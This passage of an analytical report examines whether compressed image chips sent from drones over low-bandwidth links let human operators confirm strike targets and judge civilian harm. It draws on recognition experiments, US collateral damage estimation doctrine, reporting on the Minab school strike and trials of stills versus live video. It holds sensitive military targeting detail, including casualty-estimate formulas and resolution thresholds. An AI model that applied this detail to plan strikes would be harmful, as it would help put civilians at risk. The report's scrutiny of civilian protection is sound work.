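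A whole truck in a sharp chip is probably well clear of this limit, but a person standing next to it is not. Seen from above, someone half a metre wide covers four pixels in the tight chip and two in the wide one.

### What the surroundings add

People rarely recognise a small object from its pixels alone. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured how much the rest of the picture contributes. They used 2,259 everyday photographs with objects from 55 categories, and recruited 80 people online for each of ten experiments. A box marked where the object would appear, the picture was shown for a fifth of a second, and the viewer typed one word to name the object. Some viewers saw the whole photograph and others saw only the rectangle around the object, which is essentially a tight image chip.

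When viewers saw only the rectangle cropped around an object, they correctly named 14 per cent of the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels) and 67 per cent of the largest (224 to 288 pixels). With the whole photograph, they were 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects, which works out at about 66 per cent, but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. A tight crop therefore reduces recognition most for small, distant objects, which are the ones a designer with limited bandwidth is most likely to crop tightly.

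Moderately blurring the surroundings made no measurable difference, and the benefit of including them disappeared only with very heavy blur. For medium-sized objects, blurring the object itself reduced accuracy more than blurring everything around it. A chip could therefore show the vehicle in full detail inside a coarse margin that needs little data, and the margin would still help the operator identify the vehicle. But a blurred margin could easily hide a person, so it is unsuitable for judging the risk to civilians.

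Surroundings can also mislead. When the researchers pasted objects into the wrong kind of scene, viewers did worse than with no surroundings. People partly see what they expect in a place, and this probably applies to drone images too. Compared with a blank background, viewers may be more likely to mistake a farm trailer for a launcher when it is beside a barracks, or a launcher for a trailer when it is in a farmyard.

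In the vehicle studies, however, observers made about as many errors after researchers removed the background from the pictures of the 12 military vehicles. Their task was different. A viewer who sees a field can infer that an object is more likely to be a tractor than a boat, but the field doesn't help them distinguish a T-62 from a T-72. Surroundings should therefore help an operator check the class label but do little to help identify the exact type.

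### What motion adds

A chip also removes all movement. In *Minimal videos* (2020), Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman tested how this affects recognition. They took 18 short clips of people doing things such as rowing, mopping and playing the violin. From each clip, they cut a 50-by-50-pixel square out of two to five frames, about half a second apart, then made the squares smaller or coarser or removed frames. Thirty people described each version, which counted as recognisable if more than half named both the object and the action.

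The researchers kept reducing each clip until any further reduction made it unrecognisable. This left 20 "minimal videos", each a loop of two grey frames of about 20 by 20 pixels.

| What viewers saw | Share who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Original clip (175 colour frames on average) | 94% |
| Two tiny frames, one after the other | 71% |
| The same two frames, further cropped or reduced in resolution | 28% |
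| The same two frames, side by side | 27% |
| One of the two frames | 16% |

In the mopping clip, 69 per cent of viewers recognised the action when the two frames alternated, but only 3 per cent recognised it from one frame alone and 6 per cent from the other. The side-by-side test is the most informative, because those viewers had the same pixels and lacked only the change from one frame to the next. An operator who sees two chips of the same scene side by side may likewise miss something that would be obvious if they alternated in the same place. Two such frames take up 800 bytes uncompressed, which a 50 kbit/s link can send in 0.13 seconds.

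Motion also helped people make out details. In *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021), the same researchers pointed to parts of the scene, such as an arm or the stick in a mopper's hands, and asked viewers to name them. On average, 77 per cent succeeded with the moving version. Viewers consistently struggled after the researchers removed a frame or cropped the picture.

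The researchers selected these clips because they became unrecognisable without motion, so the results do not mean that people fail to recognise 84 per cent of all activities in stills. Extra detail can also make up for missing movement. A single frame of the violinist became recognisable when it contained more pixels. But the image of a person filmed from a high-flying drone is often close to the size of these tiny clips, and a low-bandwidth link can carry few extra pixels.

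### Sharper pictures or more of them?

A link with a fixed data rate can carry more frames only if each frame is less detailed. Leachtenauer, Richardson and Garvin (1999), in *Video data compression using MPEG-2 and frame decimation*, reduced video from military drones to 6, 1.5 and 0.256 megabits per second, either by compressing it with MPEG-2, a standard video compression method, or by dropping frames. Experienced image analysts rated how interpretable the clips were and how well they would serve for particular tasks. Dropping frames worked better at low data rates.

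This is some of the best evidence for image chips, since it suggests that analysts prefer a few clear pictures to many poor ones. It is limited because the lowest rate was still five times the 50 kbit/s in Scharre's account of CODE, newer video compression needs far less data than MPEG-2, and the analysts' estimates of how well they could do a task don't show that they could do it correctly.

Swartz, Wallace and colleagues, in *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study*, measured how well operators detected, recognised and tracked military targets in imagery from real drone missions. The researchers varied frame rate, resolution and compression. Operators performed worse when the data was reduced, with frame rate having more influence on some measures and resolution on others. A designer therefore can't settle the trade-off once for all tasks, because settings chosen for reading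 a vehicle's type may be poor for following it.

Following an object requires several frames almost by definition. *Low- to mid-altitude temporal/spatial tracking requirements* describes a test in which observers watched aerial video of a moving person at different frame rates and resolutions and had to say where the person ended up. *Clutter effects on airborne tracking resolution requirements for urban vehicles* describes the same task with a vehicle that passes others with similar heat signatures. An operator can't do either task with a single chip. With 19 seconds between chips, as in the earlier ten-drone example, the operator may not be able to tell whether two successive chips show the same truck.

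BYU MAGICC Lab's *tactical seeability* extends the targeting task performance metric from images to video by adding two factors, motion blur and the object's position in the frame. Stills have an advantage on the second, because a chip puts each object the software has found in front of the operator, who doesn't have to search a moving scene for it.

### From laboratory photographs to drone images

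The laboratory percentages are probably too high for drone images of the same size in pixels, because the viewers mostly looked at familiar things from ground level. Few people know what a violinist, for example, looks like from 3,000 metres up. Overhead views hide faces, hands and most of the outline of the body, and thermal images also lose colour and printed markings.

Other differences favour the operator, who has training, can look for longer than a fifth of a second and may know the area well. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman's viewers also had to come up with a word, whereas an operator gets a label to check, which is easier but can also bias the answer. The exact numbers from the laboratory should not be applied to operators, but it seems safe to carry over the general patterns: recognising small objects depends heavily on their surroundings, motion can make up for missing detail, and recognition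 can collapse with a small loss of information.

Live video also has limits. *Drone, Inc*, an advocacy report from CorpWatch, describes identifying an individual from a Predator drone at 10,000 feet as essentially impossible where most men dress alike. Tests on operators are needed to show how well they perform with complete displays, whether those use still images or live video.

Most of these difficulties apply to carried objects. A rifle is about a metre long but only 5 centimetres wide, so in the tight truck chip it would be eight pixels long and less than half a pixel wide. Leachtenauer's earlier work on aerial photographs found that people need one to two cycles, or two to four pixels, across a detail to make it out. For a detail 5 centimetres wide, that means 1.25 to 2.5 centimetres per pixel. At that scale, a 63-pixel chip covers at most 1.6 metres of ground, which leaves little room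 for anything besides one person.

Recognising surrender or injury depends on small details of posture and on what happens next. Raised hands may be visible in a sharp still. A man lying on the ground may be wounded, asleep or taking aim, and an operator would usually have to watch him for a while to tell which. Neither the vehicle studies nor the minimal-video experiments tested whether people can recognise surrender, injury or carried weapons seen from the air, so the table's entries for these are inferences.

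| Judgement | Evidence it needs | What one tight chip can support | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle class | About 6 pixels across the vehicle for 50% success and 11 for 90%; more from above or in infrared; some surroundings if the vehicle is small | Usually enough if the vehicle fills the chip | Johnson criteria; Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman |
| Exact type | 12 to 21 pixels by the standard criteria, but perhaps 45 across the width of a truck seen from above; a view that shows the distinguishing feature | Doubtful for trucks from above and for vehicles that look alike | Vehicle tests reviewed by Leachtenauer |
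| Carried object | Roughly 1 to 2.5 cm per pixel, preferably in several frames | Very little in a chip sized for a truck; possibly enough in a chip of one person | Inference from feature size |
| Activity | Two or more frames in sequence, or a much larger and sharper still | Weak, unless posture or equipment makes the activity obvious | Ben-Yosef and colleagues, with ground-level clips |
| Surrender or injury | Fine detail of hands and posture, and enough time to see whether and how the person moves | Raised hands at best; not whether someone on the ground is wounded | Inference; untested in these experiments |

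## What does a cropped image leave out about civilians and surroundings?

An operator who recognises the truck in a chip has confirmed that the label is correct. Before approving a strike, the operator also has to determine who else the weapon would injure or kill, which identifying the truck does not establish. For example, the software can correctly identify a rocket launcher parked outside a clinic even when a strike on it would kill the people in the waiting room.

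Military doctrine separates identifying a target from judging whether and how it may be attacked. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's doctrine on choosing and attacking targets, warns that identifying something as a potential target doesn't establish what means, if any, commanders may lawfully use against it. In the US procedure, the analyst who estimates civilian harm only confirms that someone else has identified the target.

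### What targeting staffs check

US forces use a procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian property. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes it in detail, but this edition is no longer current, so some details may have changed. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) cites a version from July 2024, and Defense Daily described an intermediate version as classified.

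The 2015 text boils the procedure down to five questions that somebody must answer before an attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or other hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
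5. Is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

An image chip helps with the first question. It contributes very little to the other four.

To estimate the risk to civilians, analysts look up a collateral effects radius for the weapon and draw a circle around the aim point. The radius allows for aiming error, blast and fragments. If the circle contains nothing civilian, they rate the risk "low". Otherwise, they repeat the analysis with more restrictions on the weapon, through as many as five levels. A "low" rating still leaves some risk outside the circle. At the first three levels, an unprotected person standing there should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

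The last level produces a number. For each building or outdoor area that the weapon would affect, analysts calculate

*casualties* = (*affected area* / 1,000) × *population density* × *casualty factor*

with the area in square feet, the density in people per 1,000 square feet and a casualty factor of either 1 or 0.25. Suppose the weapon would affect 375 square feet of a shop, the table gives 8 people per 1,000 square feet and the factor is 1. The estimate is 3 casualties. The tables have separate values for day, night and special events, but unless someone has better information, the estimate is 3 whether the shop is crowded or closed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accordingly tell analysts never to present it as a precise count.

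The method also leaves out pedestrians, people in passing cars and anyone else whose presence nobody can reasonably predict. To reduce this gap, the instruction calls for pattern-of-life analysis, which means watching a place long enough to learn who comes and goes, and when. Defense Daily reported that analysts studied civilians this way during the US campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. If a commander on the ground uses local information to refine a casualty estimate, the refined figure is valid only while the identification and the pattern-of-life data are maintained. This requires continued observation, which a drone that sends one chip and moves on does not provide.

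The full procedure is unlikely to happen when an operator has a chip and a few minutes to decide. The instruction allows a quicker "field" estimate when the chance to strike is brief, usually a spoken judgement by aircrew or by an observer who directs the attack. It describes this as a degraded mode that can increase risk, and under it at least one of the people who approve the strike should be a qualified analyst. The current course for these analysts lasts five days.

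| What the harm question requires | Where staffs can get it | What compressed evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| The area the weapon would affect | Reference tables for each weapon | A position around which to draw the circle |
| People entering or leaving | Live video or observers on the ground | Anyone inside the chip at one instant, plus any people the software reports separately |
| Protected buildings nearby | Maps, recent imagery and no-strike lists of places such as hospitals and schools | A position to look up |
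| Behaviour over time | Pattern-of-life analysis | Nothing from a single chip |

### How much ground fits in a chip?

A chip of 128 by 128 pixels with a ground sample distance of 5 centimetres covers 6.4 by 6.4 metres, or 41 square metres. If we assume, for illustration, that the weapon could hurt people up to 50 metres away, the operator needs to know about a circle of 7,854 square metres, and the chip shows about 0.5 per cent of it. The real radius depends on the weapon.

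Even that half a per cent mostly shows the vehicle and the ground right beside it. The 8-metre truck from the earlier examples would not fit, but a pickup 5.5 metres long and 2 metres wide would, with about 2 metres of ground visible on either side and less than half a metre in front and behind. The image would include a person leaning on the door but not someone waiting across the road.

The table below shows how much longer a wider view takes to send and how much detail it loses. It assumes 1 bit per pixel after compression and one drone using all of a 50 kbit/s link. The last column applies the Johnson criteria to a person half a metre across.

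| Picture | Pixels | Compared with the chip | Time to send | Width of a person | Chance of detecting the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 6.4 × 6.4 m at 5 cm per pixel | 16,384 | 1 | 0.3 s | 10 pixels | almost 100% |
| 100 × 100 m at 5 cm per pixel | 4,000,000 | 244 times | 80 s | 10 pixels | almost 100% |
| 100 × 100 m at 25 cm per pixel | 160,000 | 10 times | 3.2 s | 2 pixels | 74% |
| 100 × 100 m at 50 cm per pixel | 40,000 | 2.4 times | 0.8 s | 1 pixel | 22% |

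The coarsest picture uses little data and shows where the buildings and roads are, but a person in it is a single pixel. The 25-centimetre picture is probably a worse compromise than it looks, because the Johnson figures are for uncluttered ground. On a street with bins, bollards and shadows, an operator would probably miss more people than the table suggests. An operator who detects a person also can't necessarily tell who it is. CorpWatch reports that telling a man from a woman or child requires video rated 8 on a military quality scale, and that the cameras on the first Predators rated 5.

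There is still a reasonable argument for using the link to send a tightly cropped chip. In a footnote to the five questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. If so, the sharpest possible picture of the object should save the most lives. However, the footnote gives no figures, and it describes operations in which staffs generally had other means of examining the surroundings. Without those means, a larger share of the harm would presumably come from strikes on correctly identified targets. A tight chip may also be a poor guard against misidentification, because the surroundings help people recognise small objects.

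The crop also leaves out information planners need to make a strike less dangerous. According to the instruction, most of a warhead's lethal effects occur in front of it, so planners can choose a direction of approach that points away from people. They can also move the aim point or use a different fuze. They need to know where people are to make any of these choices. For instance, a fuze that detonates the warhead in the air reduces blast damage to buildings but increases the danger to anyone standing outside.

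The area at risk can be larger when the label is correct. The method does not account for secondary explosions, such as those from fuel or stored ammunition, because nobody can predict them consistently. If the object really is a loaded rocket launcher, its rockets may injure people outside the circle the analyst drew.

### How long does the picture stay true?

Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 50 metres in 36 seconds, so a person just outside the circle when the drone took the picture could be next to the truck by then. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers the same distance in under 4 seconds. An older picture therefore cannot show that the area is still clear, even if it captured the whole circle in perfect detail.

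The picture's age should be measured when the weapon lands, so it includes the time to send the picture, the time the operator takes to decide and the time the weapon takes to arrive. In the earlier example, ten drones shared a link and a chip took 19 seconds to send. If the operator then takes 10 seconds and the weapon 20, the picture is 49 seconds old at impact and a pedestrian has had time to walk 69 metres. To be sure that no pedestrian could have walked into the 50-metre circle, the operator would need to see that the ground was empty out to about 119 metres, which is more than five times the area, and even then somebody could walk out of a building.

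Sending a picture of that larger area lengthens the delay. At 25 centimetres per pixel and 1 bit per pixel, the transfer would take about three minutes on the shared link, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 250 metres.

With live video, the operator can watch the area until the moment of release, though a pedestrian can still cover 28 metres in the 20 seconds the weapon needs to arrive. With some weapons, the operator can also call off the attack after release. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area and then dive into a target, as able to abort if conditions change. This ability is of little use to an operator whose only picture is a chip from before the launch, because the chip cannot show that conditions have changed.

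The instruction requires similar caution with moving targets. Analysts must use the weapon's flight time, the delay between clearance and launch, and the target's speed to judge whether the target will be far enough from anything civilian when the weapon detonates. Compressed evidence at least includes the time the picture was taken, so a display can show the operator how old it is.

### Three hard cases

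Suppose a military truck stops beside a bus queue of twelve people. The label is right and the chip is sharp, but the queue starts 8 metres away, outside the crop, so the operator sees a military vehicle with nobody near it. If the software's class list includes people, the drone could send a text record for each person it detects. Twelve records of 200 bytes take only 0.4 seconds on an unshared link, and the display could show twelve symbols next to the truck on the map. This works better for a queue than for a lone passer-by, because the software will probably detect at least one of twelve people but can easily miss a single person.

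The bus may also arrive in five minutes and take everyone away. If the truck is staying put, waiting could then spare them with almost no military disadvantage, but an operator who doesn't know about the queue has no reason to wait.

A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer protecting his animals. The software labels him "armed person", and the chip is good enough to confirm that label. Under the instruction, a civilian is someone who is not a member of the military and is not taking a direct part in hostilities. Carrying a weapon does not by itself make a man a member of the military or a direct participant in hostilities, so the label can be correct even when the drone is not allowed to attack him.

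Identity and harm are harder to separate in this case, because the man's surroundings and behaviour help show what he is as well as who is near him. Even the rifle may be doubtful. Heather Linebaugh, a former US Air Force imagery analyst quoted by CorpWatch, recalled video so pixelated that a weapon might have been a shovel. Watching the man for longer would help if he drives goats into a pen or joins a column of soldiers. It may not help if he stands at a gate for an hour, because a guard looks much the same whether the gate belongs to a militia or a grain warehouse. Someone who knows the village could tell what he is sooner than anyone watching through a camera.

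If a van's passengers got in before the drone took the picture, the operator sees only the roof. More pixels won't show who is under it, and a wider picture could make the operator more confident by showing an empty road. Live video isn't enough either if it starts too late or if the passengers stay inside whenever the van stops. After the 2010 US strike on a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, one of the people involved suggested that the women and children had stayed inside at stops, according to the transcript CorpWatch reproduces. Footage of the passengers boarding would help, but the drone may have stored it without sending it, or may have arrived after they left home.

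No single crop would resolve all three cases. A wider or more recent image would show the bus queue, local knowledge might identify the armed man, and only a record of what happened earlier would show who is in the van.

### Can earlier intelligence supply the rest?

Defenders of compressed evidence can argue that the drone doesn't have to send the surroundings because the ground station already has data on them. The drone can send the target's position in a few bytes, and a computer can use it to look up every building within 50 metres, check the no-strike list and display last week's satellite image with that circle drawn on it. Other sensors may be watching the same road. On this view, the operator only needs the chip to identify the target, and staff have settled most of the other questions beforehand.

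This is largely right for things that do not move, and it even works for a moving truck. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a method in which analysts measure the weapon's radius outwards from the civilian buildings along a likely route, to mark the stretches of road where a strike would come too close to them. The operator then needs only the map and the truck's latest position. Text records are small enough to keep that position current even over a poor, shared link.

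The position has to be accurate, though. CorpWatch reports that location data from drones could be wrong by up to 20 metres without skilled calibration. To allow for that error, staffs would have to check a circle with a radius of 70 metres instead of 50, which is almost twice the area. The report describes equipment from about a decade ago, and newer systems may be more accurate.

The information also has to be recent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) told commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 edition, an analyst who has no imagery less than 90 days old must explain the additional risk to the commander. These limits suit buildings but don't protect people who gather briefly, such as those in a bus queue.

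The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The weapons were cruise missiles, and nobody has reported that an image chip played any part. The strike is still a severe test of reliance on earlier intelligence, because the school was a fixed building that had been there for years, and maps and databases should get such buildings right.

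Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images showed the school and a neighbouring military base as one compound in 2013, but showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance by 2016. It also relays a CNN investigation, which found that an analyst had noticed the change, but the note was in a separate system and never reached the database staff used to build the strike list. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* dates the note to 2019. The targeting system also carried warnings that some records were out of date, and CNN's sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes despite these warnings because they wanted to save time.

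The order in which analysts updated targets made the problem worse. They reportedly started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites largely unchecked, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which also relays CNN's reporting. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Zee News reports, and some staff expected Maven, the software that combined the intelligence, to flag old or conflicting records. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

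Most of this account comes from unnamed officials quoted in the press, and the Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October 2026. The central point has been fairly consistent since March, when Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* cited two sources who said that outdated intelligence appeared to have been used. The old record concerned the target itself, so the failure was at least as much about what the building was as about what surrounded it. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. A recent image of the whole site might well have raised doubts that a 6.4-metre crop of the roof would not.

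Earlier intelligence is even weaker on people. Pattern-of-life analysis can establish that a market opens on Thursdays or that a school empties at one o'clock, and staffs can time a strike accordingly. But it describes what usually happens, so it can't predict a wedding or a broken-down bus. It also requires someone to have studied the place beforehand, which is realistic for a headquarters that analysts have watched for weeks, but much less so for a launcher that the drone's software has just found on a country road.

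For people, the argument that a chip only has to settle the target's identity holds only if another source can see the area at the time of the strike. A soldier with a working radio who can see the truck can report the bus queue, and so can a second drone with a better link. But jamming that cuts off one drone may well cut off others nearby, so planners can't count on the extra source in the conditions that led them to use chips.

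A tight chip omits very little that would change the decision when bystanders are unlikely, as with a warship far out at sea or a launcher in a desert where recent imagery shows no road or dwelling for kilometres. In populated areas, where Bode and Watts raise particular concern about loitering munitions, the same chip omits nearly everything needed to assess civilian harm.

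## Do operators do worse with still images than with live video?

In most published trials, people who searched still images found about as many targets as people who watched live video. Nearly all of these trials tested searching, usually for a victim at a disaster site. None asked people to decide whether a drone should attack an object that software had already picked out, so the results may not apply to that decision.

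### Panoramas for four, eight and twelve robots

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran the longest series of trials. According to *Asynchronous Displays for multi-UV Search Tasks*, a review of five experiments by Lewis, Wang and colleagues, the work began after RoboCup Rescue, a competition for rescue robots, limited radio bandwidth in its simulations to make them more realistic. The team replaced video with panoramas, which worked so well that the team decided to test them against uninterrupted, noise-free video.

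In the panorama experiments, participants sent simulated robots through a disaster site to look for victims. Each robot stopped where the participant told it to and panned its camera. The participant could open the panorama from a map at any time afterward. For comparison, participants did the same task with live video from every robot.

In the first experiment, reported by Velagapudi, Wang and colleagues in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Video in Multi-Robot Search*, 21 participants each controlled four robots. They found about five victims with video and four with panoramas, counting only victims they had marked to within 2 metres. Panoramas also seemed to reduce the time pressure of switching between robots, so the researchers expected stills to overtake video in larger teams, where nobody can watch every camera. Early data in *Potential scaling effects for asynchronous video in multirobot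 search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2008) supported this, as people with video did markedly worse with 12 robots.

The next experiment tested the idea on 29 people in two groups. These are the average numbers of victims they marked to within 2 metres:

| Robots | Panoramas | Live video |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.36 | 4.80 |
| 8 | 5.50 | 7.07 |
| 12 | 4.71 | 4.73 |

The predicted advantage for stills did not appear. People did better overall with video, but only because of the result with eight robots. Each group had about 15 people, so that single jump could be partly due to chance.

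The team's accounts of accuracy differ. *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports that both groups found victims equally often but that video users located them more accurately. *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) calls this advantage slight, and the later review by Lewis and colleagues reports no difference in accuracy in either panorama experiment. Overall, video users seem to have located victims slightly more accurately. This advantage matters less for target confirmation because the drone calculates the target's position and sends it with the chip, whereas the searchers had to work out where a robot had been looking.

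### The image queue

A panorama discards everything a robot films between stops. In 2011, the team replaced it with an image queue, a display that gives the operator selected still images to review one after another. The system stored every frame from every robot and worked out which part of the map each frame showed. Wang, Kolling and colleagues, in *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams*, define the priority of an image *I* as

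*u*(*I*) = area of *a*(*I*) that lies outside *a*(*J*) for every image *J* in *S*,

where *a*(*I*) is the ground visible in the image and *S* is the set of images the operator has already seen. If an image shows 40 square metres and the operator has already seen 30 of them, its priority is 10. This removes a great deal of repetition. After the robots had explored for 15 minutes, the ten best images covered 70 per cent of the explored area, and the best 100 covered 90 per cent.

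The researchers recruited 32 people from around the university, none of whom had controlled robots before. Each participant supervised 12 simulated robots for 15 minutes with live video and 15 minutes with the queue. The robots mostly steered themselves. The site covered 5,026 square metres and held 100 victims, far more than anyone could find in the time.

A follow-up the same year, *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams* by Brooks, Scerri and colleagues, added automatic target recognition (ATR), software that looks for targets in images. The software estimated the probability of a victim from the colours of clothing and skin. The researchers multiplied this probability by the coverage score, so images with a likely victim moved up the queue. The 30 participants again used both displays. With the queue, one group saw a box around each possible victim and the other saw the same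 kind of queue without boxes.

| Average per session | Video, first test | Queue, first test | Video, follow-up | Queue, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 9.10 | 8.51 | 9.03 | 8.73 |
| Victims filmed but not marked | 9.34 | 7.48 | 8.67 | 7.17 |
| Times the participant steered a robot by hand | 21.24 | 4.97 | 16.07 | 0.87 |

In both tests, the difference in the number of victims found could have been chance, but queue users missed significantly fewer of the victims that the robots had filmed. In the first test, they also made fewer false marks, about 1 per session compared with 2.4 with video, and reported a lower workload. In the follow-up, neither false marks nor overall workload differed significantly between the queue and video.

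The reduction in misses is smaller as a proportion of the victims filmed, counted as those found plus those missed. Video users missed about 51 per cent of filmed victims in the first test and queue users about 47 per cent. In the follow-up, the figures were about 49 and 45 per cent. Part of the reduction therefore came from robots filming fewer victims in the queue sessions, perhaps because participants steered the robots by hand less often. However, Lewis and colleagues point out that some of the victims counted as missed may never have appeared in the queue, in which case participants could not have marked them.

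The boxes in the follow-up did not help. People who saw them made 52.9 per cent more false marks than those who did not, and found the work more taxing. The colour software had been unrealistically accurate on simulated pictures, so the researchers added false boxes to imitate a real detector. They drew one at random on 20 per cent of the images in which the software detected little sign of a victim.

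The 52.9 per cent increase in false marks includes repeat marks on the same victim, so it does not show how many more objects people with boxes mistook for victims. The queue kept showing new images of victims whom participants had already marked, and people with boxes often marked the same victim two or three times. In a drone strike, the equivalent mistake would be to approve one truck twice, believing it was two trucks.

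Image chips give an operator much less information than this queue did. Participants saw whole frames, could open more images taken from nearby positions, and could still watch live video from any robot they selected. The system also needed every frame in its database to choose the best ones. The experiments show that one person with 12 robots can skip most of the video without finding fewer victims, but they do not test what happens when a data link prevents the person from seeing the rest.

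### Stills from the air

In the last experiment in the series, twelve people searched for targets with 11 simulated aerial drones, using either live video or a display called SUAVE, which laid selected frames over a three-dimensional model of the terrain. When marks within 100 metres of a target counted as correct, people found 5.50 targets with video and 5.67 with SUAVE. With a 50-metre limit, they did significantly better with SUAVE. Placing the frames on a map apparently helped people say where a target was, which had been the weak point of the panoramas in some accounts. Raising the number of drones to 22 brought no further gain.

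Mardell (2014), in *Assisting search and rescue through visual Attention*, tested stills with a single camera by asking people to find lost hikers in aerial photographs of wilderness. In one version, the ground scrolled past as it does in live video. In another, each still stayed on the screen until the next one replaced it, and both versions covered the ground at the same speed. People found more of the hikers with stills. In searches of this kind, however, people using stills have also wrongly identified more things as hikers.

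Mardell also tried variations such as cutting each still into tiles and enlarging them, but judged the plain still image the most effective. Skirlo, Matthews and colleagues repeated the comparison with military targets in a forest in *Comparison of relative effectiveness of video with serial visual presentation* (2016), and people again found a higher share of the targets with stills. They explain that stills lose little information when the target doesn't move. The ground typically takes five seconds to cross the camera's view, which is 150 frames at 30 frames per second, and all 150 contain nearly the same information as one image.

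This is good evidence for using stills to search for parked vehicles, and it is much closer to military use than the evidence from rescue robots. The increase in false identifications is a concern for target confirmation, because an operator who confirms a false alarm may kill someone, while a searcher who mistakes a tree stump for a hiker wastes a rescuer's time.

The trials also compared stills with live video of a higher quality than a poor link can carry, which put stills at a greater disadvantage than they would have on such a link. *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, an early study for the US Army's Mini-RPV, a small remotely piloted aircraft, tested how operators performed when video was compressed. The original video ran at 3.02 megabits per second. Compressing it 7.5-fold, to about 0.4 megabits per second, made operators significantly worse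 at recognising vehicles. Their ability to detect vehicles declined at 15-fold compression, or about 0.2 megabits per second.

Modern compression gives much better video at these bit rates, so the numbers are out of date. As video gets worse, operators probably still lose the ability to identify a vehicle before they lose the ability to notice and follow it. On a 50 kbit/s link, a few sharp stills may well work better than the only video available, even if good video would work better still.

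### Forward Observer

The published trial closest to the use of compressed evidence took place in 2023. In *Enhancing UAS Sensor Operators' Performance in Constrained Network Environments*, Purman, Dever and colleagues (2023) tested Forward Observer, a system in which software on a drone detects and labels objects, picks out events worth reporting and sends compressed images that summarise them. The participants were experienced sensor operators, who control a drone's cameras and interpret what they show. This is an advantage over the robot experiments, which mostly used people from a university community.

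The operators carried out a surveillance task under three conditions. In the first, they had immediate access to the compressed images. In the second, the images came over a limited link. In the third, the link was equally limited, but Forward Observer's software analysed the images and set the order in which they were sent. With Forward Observer, operators used their time more efficiently and needed significantly less data, and their confidence generally rose after about six minutes.

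The trial compared three ways of delivering stills and did not include live video, so it cannot show whether operators do worse with stills. The authors worked for a company, Soar Technology, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test.

The paper's abstract gives no results for correct or false identifications, and efficiency and confidence don't measure accuracy. Suppose a drone sends 20 chips, five of which show civilian vehicles that the software has labelled as launchers. An operator who confirms all 20 in a minute is very efficient, uses little data and may grow more confident, but has approved attacks on five civilian vehicles. A slower operator who rejects four of those five would score worse on every measure the abstract reports.

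The six minutes also matter because an operator who watches one area for a while can learn what is normal there, and may have good reason to grow more confident. Someone who has to approve a strike from the first chip doesn't have that time.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

It is hard to find a trial from 2025 or 2026 in which people judged the same drone targets from stills and from live video. Researchers are still studying what a drone should send over a low-bandwidth link, but they mostly test their methods with software rather than people.

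Xu (2026), in *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, compares video with short text records of events, such as several people converging on one spot. Language models used one or the other to answer questions about what had happened. On the development data, the model with event records answered 74.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 59.6 per cent for a related model with video at 100 kbit/s. A model with neither video nor records still answered 57.4 per cent correctly, because many answers were easy to guess.

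The model with video scored only 64.7 per cent even on the original frames, so its limited ability lowered its score more than the link did. Most of the questions came from staged scenes at one location. When Xu tested new footage, the event records from the onboard software were no better than receiving nothing. The system also needs a fairly capable computer, because it missed most events on a small one suitable for drones.

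At 10 kbit/s, the model given video frames correctly answered 49.8 per cent of the development questions, fewer than the model given no visual input. Very poor video may be worse than none if a viewer mistakes a blur for evidence. It is unknown whether trained operators would make the same mistake, but it would be worth testing.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a simulated search with up to five drones, in which a person types one sentence and software plans the routes. The person then only has to check the routes and the frames the drones send back. The system found the incident in most missions, but it could still leave the operator with dozens of frames to inspect. The study had no human participants, and the paper lists whether operators would catch the system's errors as the first question for a future study.

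*Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) proposes combining low-rate video with separate, sharper stills of the areas that matter. Its experiments use recorded drone footage at 15 frames per second. An operator could in principle use the video to see who is moving and the still to see what the vehicle is, but this needs to be tested with operators.

### Why a search for victims is not a strike

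Stills did well in the robot experiments largely because the alternative was watching 12 videos at once, and victims appeared on one screen while the participant was looking at another. An operator who has to confirm one truck from one drone has only one video to watch, so stills don't have that advantage. In the closest comparison, the first panorama experiment, which used four robots, people did somewhat better with video.

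The victims also stayed where they were, so an old picture was as good as a new one. Moving targets would need different methods, according to both the 2011 queue experiment and the later review. The queue chose images for the ground they covered, regardless of when a robot had taken them. For a truck on a road, that could put a ten-minute-old picture ahead of a ten-second-old one. The military targets in the forest, like the victims, did not move.

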